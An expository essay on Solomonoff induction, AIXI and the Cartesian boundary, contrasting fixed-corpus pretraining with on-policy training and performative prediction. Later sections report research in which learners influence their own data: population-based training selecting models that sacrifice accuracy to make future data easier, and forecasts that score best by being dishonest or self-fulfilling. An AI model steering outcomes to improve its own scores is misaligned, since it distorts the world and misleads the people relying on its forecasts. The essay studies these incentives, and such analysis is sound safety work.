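# Fixed-corpus pretraining, on-policy training and the Cartesian boundary of neural predictors

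## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the boundary between a reasoner and its world

A Cartesian boundary is an assumed strict separation between a reasoner and the world it reasons about, crossed only by defined inputs and outputs. It is named after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different kinds of thing that act on each other. Much of the mathematical theory of prediction assumes such a boundary. The predictor receives data from outside and assigns probabilities to what will come next, but it is not part of what it predicts.

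The assumption bears on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because developers train them in two different ways. In the first, the network learns to predict a fixed corpus, a body of text chosen before training starts and unaffected by the model. In the second, on-policy reinforcement learning, the network generates text, and the training process scores that text and adjusts the network to make high-scoring text more likely. A network trained on a fixed corpus is outside the process that produces its data, roughly where the theory puts its ideal predictor, whereas a network trained on-policy is part of that process. It is less clear how much of the boundary disappears in on-policy training, because "Cartesian" covers two conditions, and one can hold without the other.

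### Log-loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss in this example is 1.18 bits if the next word is "all" and 3.64 bits if it is "that". The loss is zero if the model gave the actual next word probability 1, and infinite if it gave that word probability 0.

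The loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Average log-loss is lowest when the forecast probabilities match the actual frequencies. If "all" follows the phrase 44 percent of the time, a forecast of 0.44 has a lower average loss than 0.3 or 0.6.

### Solomonoff induction

Around 1960, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff began working out how an ideal predictor would behave if it knew nothing in advance about the source of its data. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) presents the task as a game. On each turn, the predictor states a probability that the next bit will be 1, then the environment emits the bit, and log-loss determines the predictor's score. The environment can be anything whose output some computer program could produce.

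Solomonoff induction treats every such program as a hypothesis, with a starting weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights fall this fast because the number of possible programs doubles with each added bit, and the total weight must stay finite. As data come in, the method discards programs whose output doesn't match. Its prediction for the next bit is the weighted average of what the remaining programs print next.

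Suppose the stream so far is 010101 and only two programs reproduce it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 010101 followed by nothing but 1s. Their weights stand in the ratio 16 to 1, so the predictor gives the next bit a probability of 16/17, about 94 percent, of being 0. If a 0 does come, the longer program is out for good. (In the full theory infinitely many programs survive at every stage.)

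Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by program length. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line program can print the 9s, while the shortest program for the random digits has to list them all. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but between two reasonable languages it differs by at most the length of a translator, which is the same whatever the data.

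Hypotheses can also be random processes, in which case each gives a probability to every string of data. Write ν(x) for the probability that hypothesis ν gives to the string x, and K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that describes ν. Up to a constant factor, Solomonoff's mixture is then

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

with the sum running over all hypotheses, and the forecast that symbol a will follow x is ξ(xa)/ξ(x).

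If the true source μ is computable, it is one of the terms in the sum that defines the mixture ξ, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total log-loss exceeds that of μ itself by at most K(μ) bits, up to an additive constant. This bound does not depend on the length of the data. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total excess loss is at most about 1,000 bits, whether the stream runs for a day or forever.

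Other measures of error obey similar bounds. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) measure the error on each turn as the probability assigned to the wrong bit. For a computable sequence with a description of k bits, they put the sum of these errors at no more than k ln 2 plus a constant. Because the sum is finite even for an infinite sequence, the errors must shrink toward zero, so the predictor eventually assigns nearly all its probability to the correct bit.

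No computer can run Solomonoff induction, since that would require knowing what every possible program will eventually print. It serves as an ideal, and it can be connected fairly directly to neural networks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, start from a known result. If a network is trained by log-loss on sequences from many sources, each appearing with some prior probability, then the network with the lowest average loss is exactly the mixture of those sources weighted by those probabilities. If the weights are 2^(−K), that mixture is Solomonoff's.

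Real networks do not quite reach the lowest possible loss, and Li and Teng show that how much this weakens the guarantee depends on how common the source is. For a source with a prior probability of one in a million and a network whose loss is 0.01 bits above the minimum, the bound on total squared error rises from under 14, for the ideal mixture, to about 11,000. Li and Teng prove that no bound of a better order exists. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior probability, however, the extra error is only of the order of 0.01. A well-trained network should therefore resemble the ideal on the kinds of data that were common in its training, but it may be far off on rare ones.

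### AIXI

In every formula so far, the probability of the next symbol depends only on earlier symbols, not on the predictor's forecasts. Marcus Hutter writes in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it". He had made the same distinction a few years earlier in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, when he introduced the theoretical agent AIXI. In that paper, problems in which a system's output does not influence its environment, such as predicting sequences or classifying objects, all reduce to induction. Playing a game or searching for the lowest point of an unknown function does not, because the system's own moves help determine what it will observe.

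AIXI adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff induction. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Programs are weighted as before, and those that predicted past percepts incorrectly are still eliminated.

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions. For each available action, the agent calculates the total reward it can expect up to a fixed horizon, averaging over the percepts that its surviving hypotheses predict and assuming that it will pick the best available action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. The notation differs only slightly from Solomonoff's, because the probability of the next percept now depends on past actions as well as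 past percepts. But the actions enter only as inputs, and no hypothesis includes an account of where they came from.

### Why both count as Cartesian

Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* calls reasoners "Cartesian" if they assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environments, and gives Solomonoff induction as the standard example. Soares pictures Solomonoff's predictor behind a wall with one narrow slit, through which sensory data come in. In the same picture, Hutter's AIXI has a second slit, through which actions go out, but the wall is otherwise intact.

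Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant prefer the word "dualistic". Their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is playing real life. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is smaller than the world she is trying to understand and made of the same stuff, so the world can change her by routes other than her senses. She can also reason about herself and try to improve herself. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but Demski and Garrabrant complain that nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy. Hutter himself does not dispute the description of AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI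 a "Cartesian dualist" and also uses the video-game comparison.

The boundary is more than a way of drawing the diagram, because the mathematics enforces it. All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so no program on its list can be a world with AIXI running inside it. Limiting the agent's computing power does not help much. Soares considers an inductor that entertains only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. To consult all of them, the inductor must itself run for more than t steps per turn. So must any world that contains it. Every such world is therefore missing from its list, and the inductor gives probability zero to its own existence. (Critics trace several alleged flaws of AIXI to this gap, among them a failure to grasp that an anvil dropped on its hardware would end it.)

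Naturalized induction was meant to supply the missing method of learning from data, one that treats the reasoner, its inputs and its hypotheses as part of the physical world it is learning about. Soares wanted a problem statement as exact as Solomonoff's and listed three things it would need. The first is a set of possible environments. Presumably these should be the ones that contain the reasoner, but no one has managed to say precisely what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The second is a scoring rule, which would have to settle whether a reasoner gets credit for building itself a new sensor or for acting on its environment to make it easier to predict. This question doesn't arise in Solomonoff's game, where neither is possible. The third is a measure of simplicity for whole physical worlds. Soares had no answers to these problems in 2015. Researchers have since proposed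 several embedded variants of AIXI, but none fills the role for an embedded reasoner like Emmy that AIXI fills for Alexei, who is separate from his environment.

### Causal and representational separation

Discussions of Cartesian reasoners tend to conflate two conditions. Causal separation means that a predictor's outputs do not affect the data it learns from. Representational separation means that none of a reasoner's hypotheses about the world can contain the reasoner itself.

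Solomonoff induction has both causal and representational separation. AIXI has only representational separation, because its actions help determine its next percept but its hypotheses cannot represent AIXI itself. An astronomer predicting an eclipse has only causal separation, because she can believe that she is made of the same matter as the moon but her forecast will not move it. A pollster who knows that her published numbers sway voters has neither. So neither condition implies the other, and evidence that one has failed does not settle whether the other has.

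For a neural network, the two questions call for different kinds of evidence. Anyone who can inspect the training data and code can settle whether the network's outputs enter its training data. Whether it can represent itself is harder to establish, because a network does not keep an explicit list of hypotheses. What it has learned about the source of its data is spread across its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Soares's argument about the time-limited inductor does not carry over directly either, because it concerns hypotheses that simulate an entire environment step by step, and a network might need only a rough model. A network that predicts articles about language models well has presumably learned something about systems of its own kind. This falls short of representing itself as part of the source of its data, but a network is computable, so it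 does not face the obstacle that rules out such a hypothesis for AIXI.

### How a language model is made

Developers usually build a language model in three broad stages. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages and the objective of each. In pretraining, the network outputs a probability for each token in a very large corpus given the tokens before it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to lower the log-loss. To generate text with the resulting base model, one samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats.

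Supervised fine-tuning comes next and keeps the same loss, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count toward the loss. In the *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe, these were 27 billion tokens, about 61 percent of the total. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this stage as imitation of an expert. The expert is often another model. For example, the developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, mainly used two existing models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to write the fine-tuning tasks and worked solutions. These examples still came from outside the models being trained.

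Reinforcement learning changes that. The model generates a complete response to a prompt, known as a rollout, and a reward function scores it. The score may come from a second network trained on human preferences, from another language model acting as judge, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Training then raises the probability of responses that earned high rewards, without anyone supplying the right next token. Yang and colleagues describe this setup in terms close to Hutter's, with each token as an action, the prompt and the text so far as the current state, and the model as the policy, which is the rule that gives a probability to each possible output in each context.

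The order of the stages varies a good deal. Many developers add what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls mid-training, a further round of prediction on selected mathematics, science and code that prepares the model for reinforcement learning. Three of the six *K2-Horizon* models were fine-tuned after reinforcement learning instead of before it, and two others had no reinforcement learning. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) had three reinforcement-learning runs with short bouts of fine-tuning in between. Its developers said they put so much effort into reinforcement learning because the base model had never been trained on its own rollouts.

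## Why training on a fixed corpus keeps the predictor out of its own data

During pretraining, a network makes an enormous number of predictions, but none of them becomes training text. This follows from how each training step works, and it holds however capable the network is.

### One step of pretraining

At each step, the training program draws a batch of passages from the corpus. Suppose one of them begins "So long and thanks for that". At every position, the network outputs probabilities for the next token from only the tokens before it. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the loss on the word "that" is 3.64 bits. The network then predicts the following token from the context "So long and thanks for that", even though it rated "all" most likely as the last word. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the network always continues from the true preceding tokens rather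 than its own guesses.

The program averages the losses over all positions in the batch. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the average loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then discards the predictions, and the next batch is the same whatever the network predicted.

Write D(x) for the probability that the program draws passage x, and p_θ(x) for the probability that a network with parameters θ gives to the whole passage, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. If all passages have the same length, the objective is, up to a constant factor,

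L(θ) = E_D[−log p_θ(x)] = −Σ D(x) · log p_θ(x),

with the sum running over all passages. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

∇L(θ) = −Σ D(x) · ∇log p_θ(x).

The corpus distribution D does not depend on θ, so it appears only as a constant weight on each passage. If it did depend on θ, the product rule would add a second term to the gradient, −Σ ∇D(x) · log p_θ(x), for the change in loss caused by a change in the data. Following that term could lower the loss by making the text more predictable, without improving the forecasts. On a fixed corpus the term is exactly zero. A network in pretraining is outside its data by construction, in the sense that no setting of its parameters would alter the data.

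A simple example is a corpus of single bits, 70 percent of them 1s, and a network whose only parameter, θ, sets the probability it gives to a 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the average log loss with respect to θ, using natural logarithms, is p − 0.7. Training therefore moves p toward 0.7, which stays the same throughout because the corpus is fixed.

In general, the expected loss equals the entropy of D, which is the same for every network, plus a measure of the mismatch between D and p_θ that is zero only when the two agree. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use this decomposition to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of how people prepare the corpus. When developers filter out spam or count an encyclopedia twice, they replace D with a reweighted distribution, and the best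 possible predictor then matches that distribution. The log-loss measures only how well the predictor fits the distribution the developers supply, not whether they chose the right weighting.

### A generator that contradicts its predictor

Without a fixed target, the data can be chosen to defeat the predictor. For example, a generator could read the predictor's probability for the next bit and emit whichever bit is less likely, or 1 if they tie. The predictor then never gives the actual bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. A predictor that ignored the data and always answered one half would lose exactly one bit per symbol.

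A simple counting predictor estimates the probability of a 1 as (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, so the generator emits 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, and the generator emits 0. The estimate returns to 1/2 and the generator emits 1, then the estimate rises to 3/5 and the generator emits 0, and so on. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is very simple, but the predictor never does better than chance on it.

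For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it fails to predict. Legg (2006) proves this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, first for predictors that output a definite guess. The program generating the sequence contains a copy of the predictor, runs it on the sequence so far, and outputs the opposite of its guess. This program is only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor, so simple predictors fail on simple sequences. For predictors that output probabilities, the generating program estimates those probabilities by simulation, and the predictor does no significantly better than random guessing.

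*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives a lower bound on the predictor's loss in the probabilistic case. No program can always decide whether two computable real numbers are equal, so Suwandi's generator uses an estimate of the predictor's probability accurate to within 1/8. The predictor may then give the actual bit a probability of up to 5/8, so its loss is at least log₂(8/5), or about 0.68 bits per symbol. A neural network outputs numbers of finite precision, which a program can compare exactly, so the lower bound for a network is one bit per symbol.

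No computable generator can contradict Solomonoff's predictor at every symbol, because the generator would have to run the predictor, which is uncomputable. The loss bound leads to the same conclusion, since the predictor's total loss is finite on any computable sequence, whereas a loss of one bit per symbol would grow without limit.

A network is computable, so it has no such immunity. In practice, it is protected because its outputs do not reach the corpus and the people who wrote the corpus did not work out those outputs in advance. The second condition matters because a generator that can run a copy of the predictor does not need a live connection to it. The sequence 101010… could have been in a book printed a century ago, and Suwandi points out that the obstruction "already holds without interaction". Someone with a network's training code, starting parameters and random seed could in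 principle compute, before the run began, a corpus that contradicted the network at every token of a single pass. The network would then do no better than chance, even though its outputs had no effect on its data.

A fixed corpus does not change when the predictor improves. Legg shows that every computable sequence has some predictor that learns it and is hardly more complex than the sequence itself. For example, a predictor that counted pairs of bits would learn 101010… after a few symbols. If the sequence were already written down, that predictor would keep getting it right, but a live generator would switch to outputting the opposite of whatever the new predictor predicts. Better networks can therefore bring their loss on a fixed corpus D closer to a minimum set by the entropy of the text, whereas no network can get below one bit per symbol against the live generator.

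### Training networks on random programs

A network in pretraining has the same causal position as Solomonoff's predictor, but it does not necessarily make similar predictions. The most direct way to make its predictions similar is to train it on the outputs of random programs. A network with the lowest possible log-loss reproduces the mixture of sources it was trained on, so this training should push it toward Solomonoff's mixture.

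Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to try this, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They wrote random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for at most 1,000 steps on 200 memory cells, keeping up to 256 symbols of output. They showed that as such limits rise, the distribution of outputs approaches Solomonoff's. They then trained five kinds of network, in three sizes each, for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences. The networks included transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time.

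Solomonoff's predictions are uncomputable, so nobody could check the networks against them. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper limit on the ideal loss, which they computed from shortened versions of the programs and described as loose. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, and larger ones generally did better. For a stricter test, they used separate networks and a simpler family of sources, in which the chance of each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An exact method for averaging over that family exists, and the largest transformer and LSTM matched it. This is good evidence that log-loss training can produce a real mixture over hypotheses, though over a far smaller class than all programs.

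Other results were weaker. Transformers trained on program outputs showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers did badly, while the LSTMs did much better. Solomonoff's predictor would have kept improving as the sequence got longer.

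A year later, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaced the random programs with random neural networks. Bloem fed noise through an LSTM with random parameters, passed some of the output through more random LSTMs to add structure, and trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long. Before training them on any human text, Bloem tested the transformers on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript and the source code of Linux, and compared them with a Markov model, which predicts each character from the frequencies of up to five preceding characters in the same context. The transformers did substantially better than the Markov model, and larger transformers did better still.

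On most of the artificial test sets, however, the transformers failed to beat the Markov model. One test set was a series of blocks, each made of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. The ideal loss is half a bit per character, because the first half of each block determines the second. A very short program describes this rule, so Solomonoff's predictor would learn it quickly, and Bloem acknowledges that a truly universal model would have no trouble with it. Pretraining on random computation evidently teaches regularities that carry over to ordinary text and code, but a network that misses such a short rule is not strictly weighting hypotheses by program length.

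In both experiments, a program kept producing new sequences during the run, so there was no corpus in the everyday sense. The networks were still outside their data, because what they learned did not affect the distribution of those sequences. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed this independence. They trained a generator, which writes programs, together with a learner, which predicts the programs' outputs under ordinary log-loss. Both networks started from random parameters. The generator earns a reward when the learner's gradient on a program's output aligns with the recent direction of change in the learner's parameters, so it comes to write programs that build on what the learner has begun to learn.

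Cowsik and colleagues compared this with drawing programs from a fixed distribution that favours short ones. The learner's loss on real text, images and speech fell much more slowly with the fixed distribution. In 164 million draws from it they found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones, whereas the trained generator had produced examples of every kind by round 512. (All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters.)

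The learner in this experiment trains only by log-loss, yet its state affects what it will see next, so log-loss alone does not prevent a predictor from influencing its own data. The learner's update has no term for the resulting change in D, but only because the procedure ignores that change, which does not occur with a fixed corpus.

### Where the likeness to Solomonoff induction fails

Zenil and colleagues tested ordinary language models instead of specially trained ones. They gave 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, streams of digits from a class of 177,591 programs, and compared their losses with that of a simple predictor that uses only digit frequencies. A mixture that gives a hypothesis a weight of 0.10 can never have a total loss more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, above that hypothesis's loss. None of the models stayed within 3.32 bits of the frequency predictor. After 24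 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind it and the median was 36.5 bits behind.

A mixture could give the frequency predictor less than the chosen weight of 0.10. Over 256 digits, the three closest models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind that predictor, as a mixture would if it gave the predictor a weight between about 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192. Others kept falling further behind, which no mixture that included the frequency predictor could do. Digit streams from random programs are presumably rare in the text these models learned from, and Li and Teng's analysis allows large errors on rare sources. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that language models are universal predictors, but weaker evidence about how closely they resemble a mixture on familiar kinds of text.

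Part of the gap comes from finite capacity. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself take at least about n bits to describe. A trained network's description is no longer than its parameter file plus the code that runs it, so the network cannot learn some sequences whose programs are only slightly longer than that, however much of the sequence it sees. Suwandi proves that a fixed computable predictor's excess loss, relative to any mixture that includes every computable sequence of bits, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the data. Li and Teng's guarantee assumes that the excess stays below a fixed amount, so it can apply to a real network only up to some finite length.

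Limited memory can also increase a predictor's loss. In one of Suwandi's examples, the second bit always equals the first, and a predictor that doesn't remember the first bit has a loss of one bit on the second, no matter how long it trains.

Gradient descent causes a different problem because it changes the parameters a little at a time, so it finds only solutions it can reach through a series of small improvements. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an informal discussion between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, gives the example of predicting whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. The rule is short, and simple linear algebra recovers the subset from examples. But on random inputs, a guess that has all but one member of the subset right predicts no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about how to improve. Solomonoff's predictor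 avoids this problem because it starts with every program and only needs to eliminate the ones that fail.

The third difference is that nobody has written down a list of hypotheses for a neural network, with a weight for each. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) surveys work showing that transformers can carry out any computation if suitably extended, for example by letting them write out intermediate steps. This work shows that suitable parameter settings exist, but not which ones training favours. Zenil and colleagues observe that the log-loss doesn't weight programs by their length, so any preference for simple explanations must come from elsewhere, such as the architecture or the choice of data.

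Lucius suggests that if a simple function corresponds to many more parameter settings than a complicated one, a random setting that fits the data will probably implement something simple. Dmitry objects that training does not pick settings at random, and thinks that what gradient descent can find matters even more than how many settings there are. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a result for a modified objective, which adds a penalty on the size of the parameters to the log-loss. With the right strength of penalty, the network that minimises this objective compresses its data almost as well as the best combination of a program and a record of what the program leaves unexplained. The ratio of the two compressed lengths tends to 1 as the tasks grow more complex. The result applies to the exact minimum, which gradient descent may never reach.

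These failures all concern how well a network predicts, but the network is causally separate from its corpus whether its predictions are good or bad.

### What "by construction" leaves open

The derivation of the gradient holds whatever the passages are about. A corpus can contain textbooks on neural networks, conversations with chatbots and arguments about whether language models understand anything. It could even contain a company's announcement of the model it is about to train on that corpus. In that case the developers' plans led to both the announcement and the model, and the model's outputs had no effect on either.

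Training on a fixed corpus separates a network from its data causally but not representationally. The network can in principle represent the hypothesis that a similar network wrote the passage it is predicting. If the corpus includes the output of a similar earlier model, that hypothesis will sometimes be correct, and using it will lower the loss. The hypothesis that the network itself wrote the passage during the current run is false for every passage in the corpus, but the objective does not prevent the network from representing it.

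The gradient also doesn't correct predictions for contexts where D is zero. Suwandi makes this point about agents that act, but it applies equally to text. Even a predictor with the lowest possible loss can assign any probabilities after a context that never occurs in training. This matters little while the network is predicting the corpus. When it generates text, a few unusual tokens can produce a context that the corpus doesn't contain.

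In a fixed corpus, the sampling of passages must be fixed as well as their text. Suppose a program selects the passages on which the current network has the highest loss and trains on them more often. The text was fixed before the run, but the sampling weights D(x) now depend on θ. The same happens more slowly if developers adjust the data mixture during a run in response to the loss. In both cases, the network's predictions influence which sentences it sees next, although they cannot add new sentences to the corpus.

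The argument covers only one training run, in which the corpus is fixed relative to the network training on it. Once a model is in use, some of its text ends up on the web, and developers who collect a new corpus there will pick some of it up. In the next run, D is again a constant, but its value depends partly on the parameters that the last run produced.

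## What happens when predictions change the data they are scored on

Forecasts often affect the events they predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extends the usual theory of learning to such cases. The loss function can stay the same as in pretraining, and only the data distribution changes, from D to D(θ), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ.

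### Stable and optimal forecasts

On a fixed corpus, the best model is simply the one with the lowest average loss on D. Once D depends on the model, "best" can mean two things. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it brings about, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself bring about. Writing ℓ for the loss, the two definitions are

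- stable: θ_S is the θ that minimises E_D(θ_S)[ℓ(x; θ)],
- optimal: θ_O is the θ that minimises E_D(θ)[ℓ(x; θ)].

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a concert will sell out, and readers hurry to buy tickets when p is high. Let the true probability of a sell-out be 0.2 + 0.6p, so that it is 20 percent if the newspaper forecasts 0 and 80 percent if it forecasts 1.

A newspaper that ignores its own influence might start by publishing p = 0.9. Concerts then sell out 74 percent of the time, so it retrains and publishes 0.74. Now they sell out 64.4 percent of the time, and it retrains again. Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 0.6, so the forecasts converge to 0.5. At that point the forecast is calibrated, because half the concerts sell out, and the average log-loss is 0.693 (using natural logarithms).

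A newspaper that takes its influence into account can get a lower loss. Its expected loss is

L(p) = −(0.2 + 0.6p) · log p − (0.8 − 0.6p) · log(1 − p),

which is lowest, at about 0.665, when p is about 0.84 or 0.16. With a forecast of 0.84, concerts sell out only 70 percent of the time, so the forecast is wrong by 14 percentage points. The loss is still lower because, as on a fixed corpus, it consists of the entropy of the outcomes plus the mismatch between forecast and frequency. Moving from 0.5 to 0.84 adds about 0.055 of mismatch but removes about 0.083 of entropy, since an event with a 70 percent chance is easier to predict than a coin flip.

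The same trade-off appears in the gradient. Take again the network with a single parameter θ and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). On a fixed corpus with 70 percent 1s, its gradient was p − 0.7. Here the full gradient is

dL/dθ = [p − (0.2 + 0.6p)] − 0.6 · p(1 − p) · θ.

The bracket moves the forecast toward the observed frequency. The last term accounts for the change in the data and vanishes on a fixed corpus. If training follows only the bracket, the forecast ends at 0.5. If it follows both terms, 0.5 becomes a local maximum of the loss, and any small deviation sends the forecast toward 0.84 or 0.16. The data, the loss function and the network are the same in both cases, so the training rule determines whether the network is rewarded for influencing the data.

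Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable model if the loss curves upward steeply and smoothly enough and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining may not converge. For instance, if publishing a forecast p made the true probability 1 − p, a newspaper that began at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. Small gradient steps would still bring it to 0.5. With the generator that always contradicts its predictor, no forecast matches the probability it produces, so retraining has no stable forecast to reach. Perdomo and colleagues also show that under similar conditions the stable and optimal models lie close together. They are far apart in the concert example because the forecast's influence is so strong.

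### Proper scoring rules

Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. This guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of the guarantee still holds when the report influences the outcome.

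They call a forecast honest if it equals the probability of the event once the forecast is public, which makes it a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if the probability varies continuously with the forecast. But for every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct cases in which the only honest forecast does not get the best score. They also show that if the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

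The reason is that, near an honest forecast, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the gain from making the event more predictable grows in direct proportion to it. For example, suppose the honest forecast is 0.6 and each extra percentage point of forecast raises the true probability by 0.2 points. Expected log-loss is then lowest at a forecast of about 0.63, and the event happens 60.6 percent of the time. The concert example is unusual in that the gradient is zero at 0.5, because a small change in probability there has no first-order effect on entropy.

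The maximum error depends on the forecaster's influence. For two outcomes and a quadratic score, a bound derived by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the forecast is off by at most half the influence. If the true probability changes by 0.1 percentage points for each percentage point change in the forecast, the forecast can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average straight-line distance between the forecast and true distributions was 0.10.

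With two possible outcomes, some proper scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by weighting accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so replacing log-loss with another proper scoring rule would not remove the problem.

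Training can produce honest forecasts if it holds the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then updates those probabilities and repeats. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and gradient descent of this kind do so under suitable conditions. If several forecasts would be honest, the procedure ends at one of them. In their example of a bank run, readers withdraw money according to the published risk, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all prove accurate. Retraining ends at 10 percent if it starts below 60 and at 90 percent if it starts above. The starting point therefore helps determine whether the bank survives, even though the method never rewards the forecaster for either outcome.

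### Selection from outside the training step

A training step that ignores how predictions influence later data can be part of a larger process that takes this influence into account. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using learners that could improve their later scores by changing their own data. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner would not learn to act on it, however much capacity and training it had.

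In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable on the next turn, so a bad guess now lowers the loss later. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current turn, but a full point less on the next. The agent trains only for the current turn's reward, so it should defect.

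Ordinary learners behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the bad guess or cooperated, although neither the loss nor the individual training step had changed. Learners that had improved their own future data were performing better at selection time, so population-based training copied them.

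Longer horizons explain only part of the effect, which appeared even when selection took place after every turn. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, and so has a high reward when selection happens. This correlation can cause a learner to make errors even without outer selection. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, continued to cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs because it attributed benefits from the last move to the current one.

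Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulation of a news site. In it, showing a user an article increases the user's interest in that topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. Recommenders trained this way changed their audience more than those trained without it only when their accuracy was above 60 percent, and less accurate ones changed it less.

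The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner improves its future data, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in the two simple tests, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation. These toy environments were built to reward influence, so they provide little evidence of how often influence would be rewarded elsewhere. They do show that ruling out such a reward requires knowing how developers choose which models to keep, as well as inspecting the loss and the gradient.

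### Would a predictor trained on fixed data steer the world?

With a fixed corpus and no outer selection, training cannot reward a predictor for influencing the data it is scored on. A separate question is what the resulting predictor would do once people start acting on its forecasts. Several AI safety researchers argued about this in 2019, after Abram Demski published a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a powerful forecasting machine that might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

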